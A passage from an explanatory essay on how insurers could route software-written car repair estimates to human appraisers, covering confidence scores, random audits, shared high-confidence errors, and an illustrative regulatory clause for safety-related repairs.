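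The advantage depends on how well the score identifies faulty estimates. If the 2,000 estimates were chosen at random, about 80 would be faulty and the appraisers would catch 60 of them, half as many as with the quick check. Because the appraisers catch 75% of the faulty estimates they review, the score has to place more than 160 faulty estimates (40% of all faulty ones) among the 2,000 for them to catch more than the 120 they would with the quick check.

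Jain and colleagues showed that this kind of routing can work. Their AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, a higher share than people did. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Routing helped because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

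The insurer still needs to know how many of the unreviewed estimates are faulty. In the example, 80 of those 8,000 estimates (1%) are faulty. A random sample of 300 should include about three faulty ones, and auditing it at 30 minutes per estimate would take another 150 hours. That is 50 hours per faulty estimate, compared with about four hours in the main review, so the audit is mainly a way to measure how common faults are.

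This measurement is rough. If the auditors find three faulty estimates in 300, the whole pile could plausibly contain anywhere from about 17 to 230. There is also about a 5% chance that the sample would contain none. The auditors may also miss some because faulty estimates are so rare in this pile. They should therefore compare each estimate with the full procedure after the shop has dismantled the car and before the driver gets it back.

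### When the routing score is confidently wrong

A confidence score can fail badly if the software repeatedly makes the same mistake with high confidence. Suppose an update stops the software from adding radar calibrations for one popular car. The missing line has no confidence score, so the estimate looks safe.

If this error accounts for 200 of the 400 faulty estimates, none of those 200 will reach a reviewer. If the score still flags 80% of the other 200, appraisers will see 160 faulty estimates and catch 120. The insurer is then no better off than with a six-minute check of everything, and 240 faulty estimates pass with no review. Spending longer on the 2,000 selected estimates wouldn't catch any of those 240.

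In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight versions of a GPT-4o setup to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic. For 191 questions, all eight versions chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. An insurer that runs its software several times and has people review only the claims on which the runs disagree would miss shared errors like these.

The cut-off for review can also be arbitrary. With the same threshold, Yorke's versions flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of questions for a person, depending on the version, although their accuracy was almost the same. Part of the difference came from how the study extracted the scores. At those rates, appraisers would receive between 90 and 4,100 of 10,000 estimates. With 4,100, the 1,000 hours would allow less than 15 minutes each.

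A random audit is the best protection because it doesn't use the score. If 240 of the 8,000 estimates are faulty, a sample of 300 should contain about nine faulty ones instead of three, and most would probably involve the same car. The insurer could then recheck every estimate for that model, including those for cars already back on the road. It could also send some estimates to a reviewer regardless of score, such as those for cars with a sensor near the damage. That rule would have caught this error, as long as the insurer's list of sensors was correct.

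### An illustrative clause

The following clause illustrates how a law or industry code could combine these measures for repair decisions that affect safety. It isn't an existing rule, and a lawyer would have to define its terms.

> This clause applies to every repair plan for damage to or near a structural part, airbag, seat belt, brake, steering part or driver-assistance sensor. It applies whether a person or software wrote the plan, and whether or not the insurer has reduced it.

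This wording covers unsafe approvals, which rules about denials miss. It also covers simple software that might not count as AI. However, "near" is too broad, since it could include almost any modern bumper, so carmakers or regulators would have to define the relevant areas for each model. The wording also wouldn't cover cash settlements if nobody writes a repair plan.

> Between dismantling the damaged area and reassembling it, the repairer must list every safety operation the manufacturer's current procedures require and mark each as included or left out, with a reason.

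Software may prepare the list. The list makes an omission visible, and the timing gives the repairer a chance to find the bent bracket. But the repairer can still overlook damage, and some procedures are unclear. Shops would also have to pay for access to the procedures and the time to use them.

> A person trained to use those procedures must approve leaving out any listed operation and cite evidence that the operation is unnecessary. Adding an operation doesn't require such evidence.

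This directs people's time to the decisions most likely to cause harm and makes wrongful deletions harder. If the list is complete and the plan includes everything on it, nobody has to review the plan again. It also creates some unnecessary work, particularly if carmakers require more than safety justifies, and a reviewer in a hurry might cite a page without reading it.

The reviewer may delay the repair to investigate a safety concern, and does not need a manager's permission to do so. Employers and insurers must not reward or penalise a reviewer for agreeing with software or for reducing repair costs.

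Without this protection, the reviewer may have formal authority but be unable to use it. The protection would be hard to enforce, though, because a manager can apply the same pressure through speed targets, and an insurer can quietly send less work to a shop that often objects.

> Before returning the car, a technician must confirm that the shop completed each included operation, and attach the calibration and scan reports.

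A correct plan doesn't help if the technician skips the calibration. An investigator can later check the reports, but a clean scan doesn't prove that the radar is aimed accurately, and a dishonest shop could attach a report from another car.

Any insurer or repair group that relies on human review must test each year how many omissions its reviewers catch and how many needed operations they remove. It must also audit a random sample of repair plans that no reviewer saw, and report the results to the regulator. If review does not reduce the number of unsafe plans, the company must change the review process or stop relying on it.

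This applies Green's burden of proof to repairs. A company could cheat by planting errors that are easy to find, so the regulator should choose some of the test cases. Independent shops are exempt because they repair too few cars to get a meaningful result, but a trade association could run a shared test for them. The hardest problem is deciding what to do when a company fails. Ordering it to return to estimates written entirely by people could make repairs less safe if those people omit more than the software does, so the regulator would have to test the people too.
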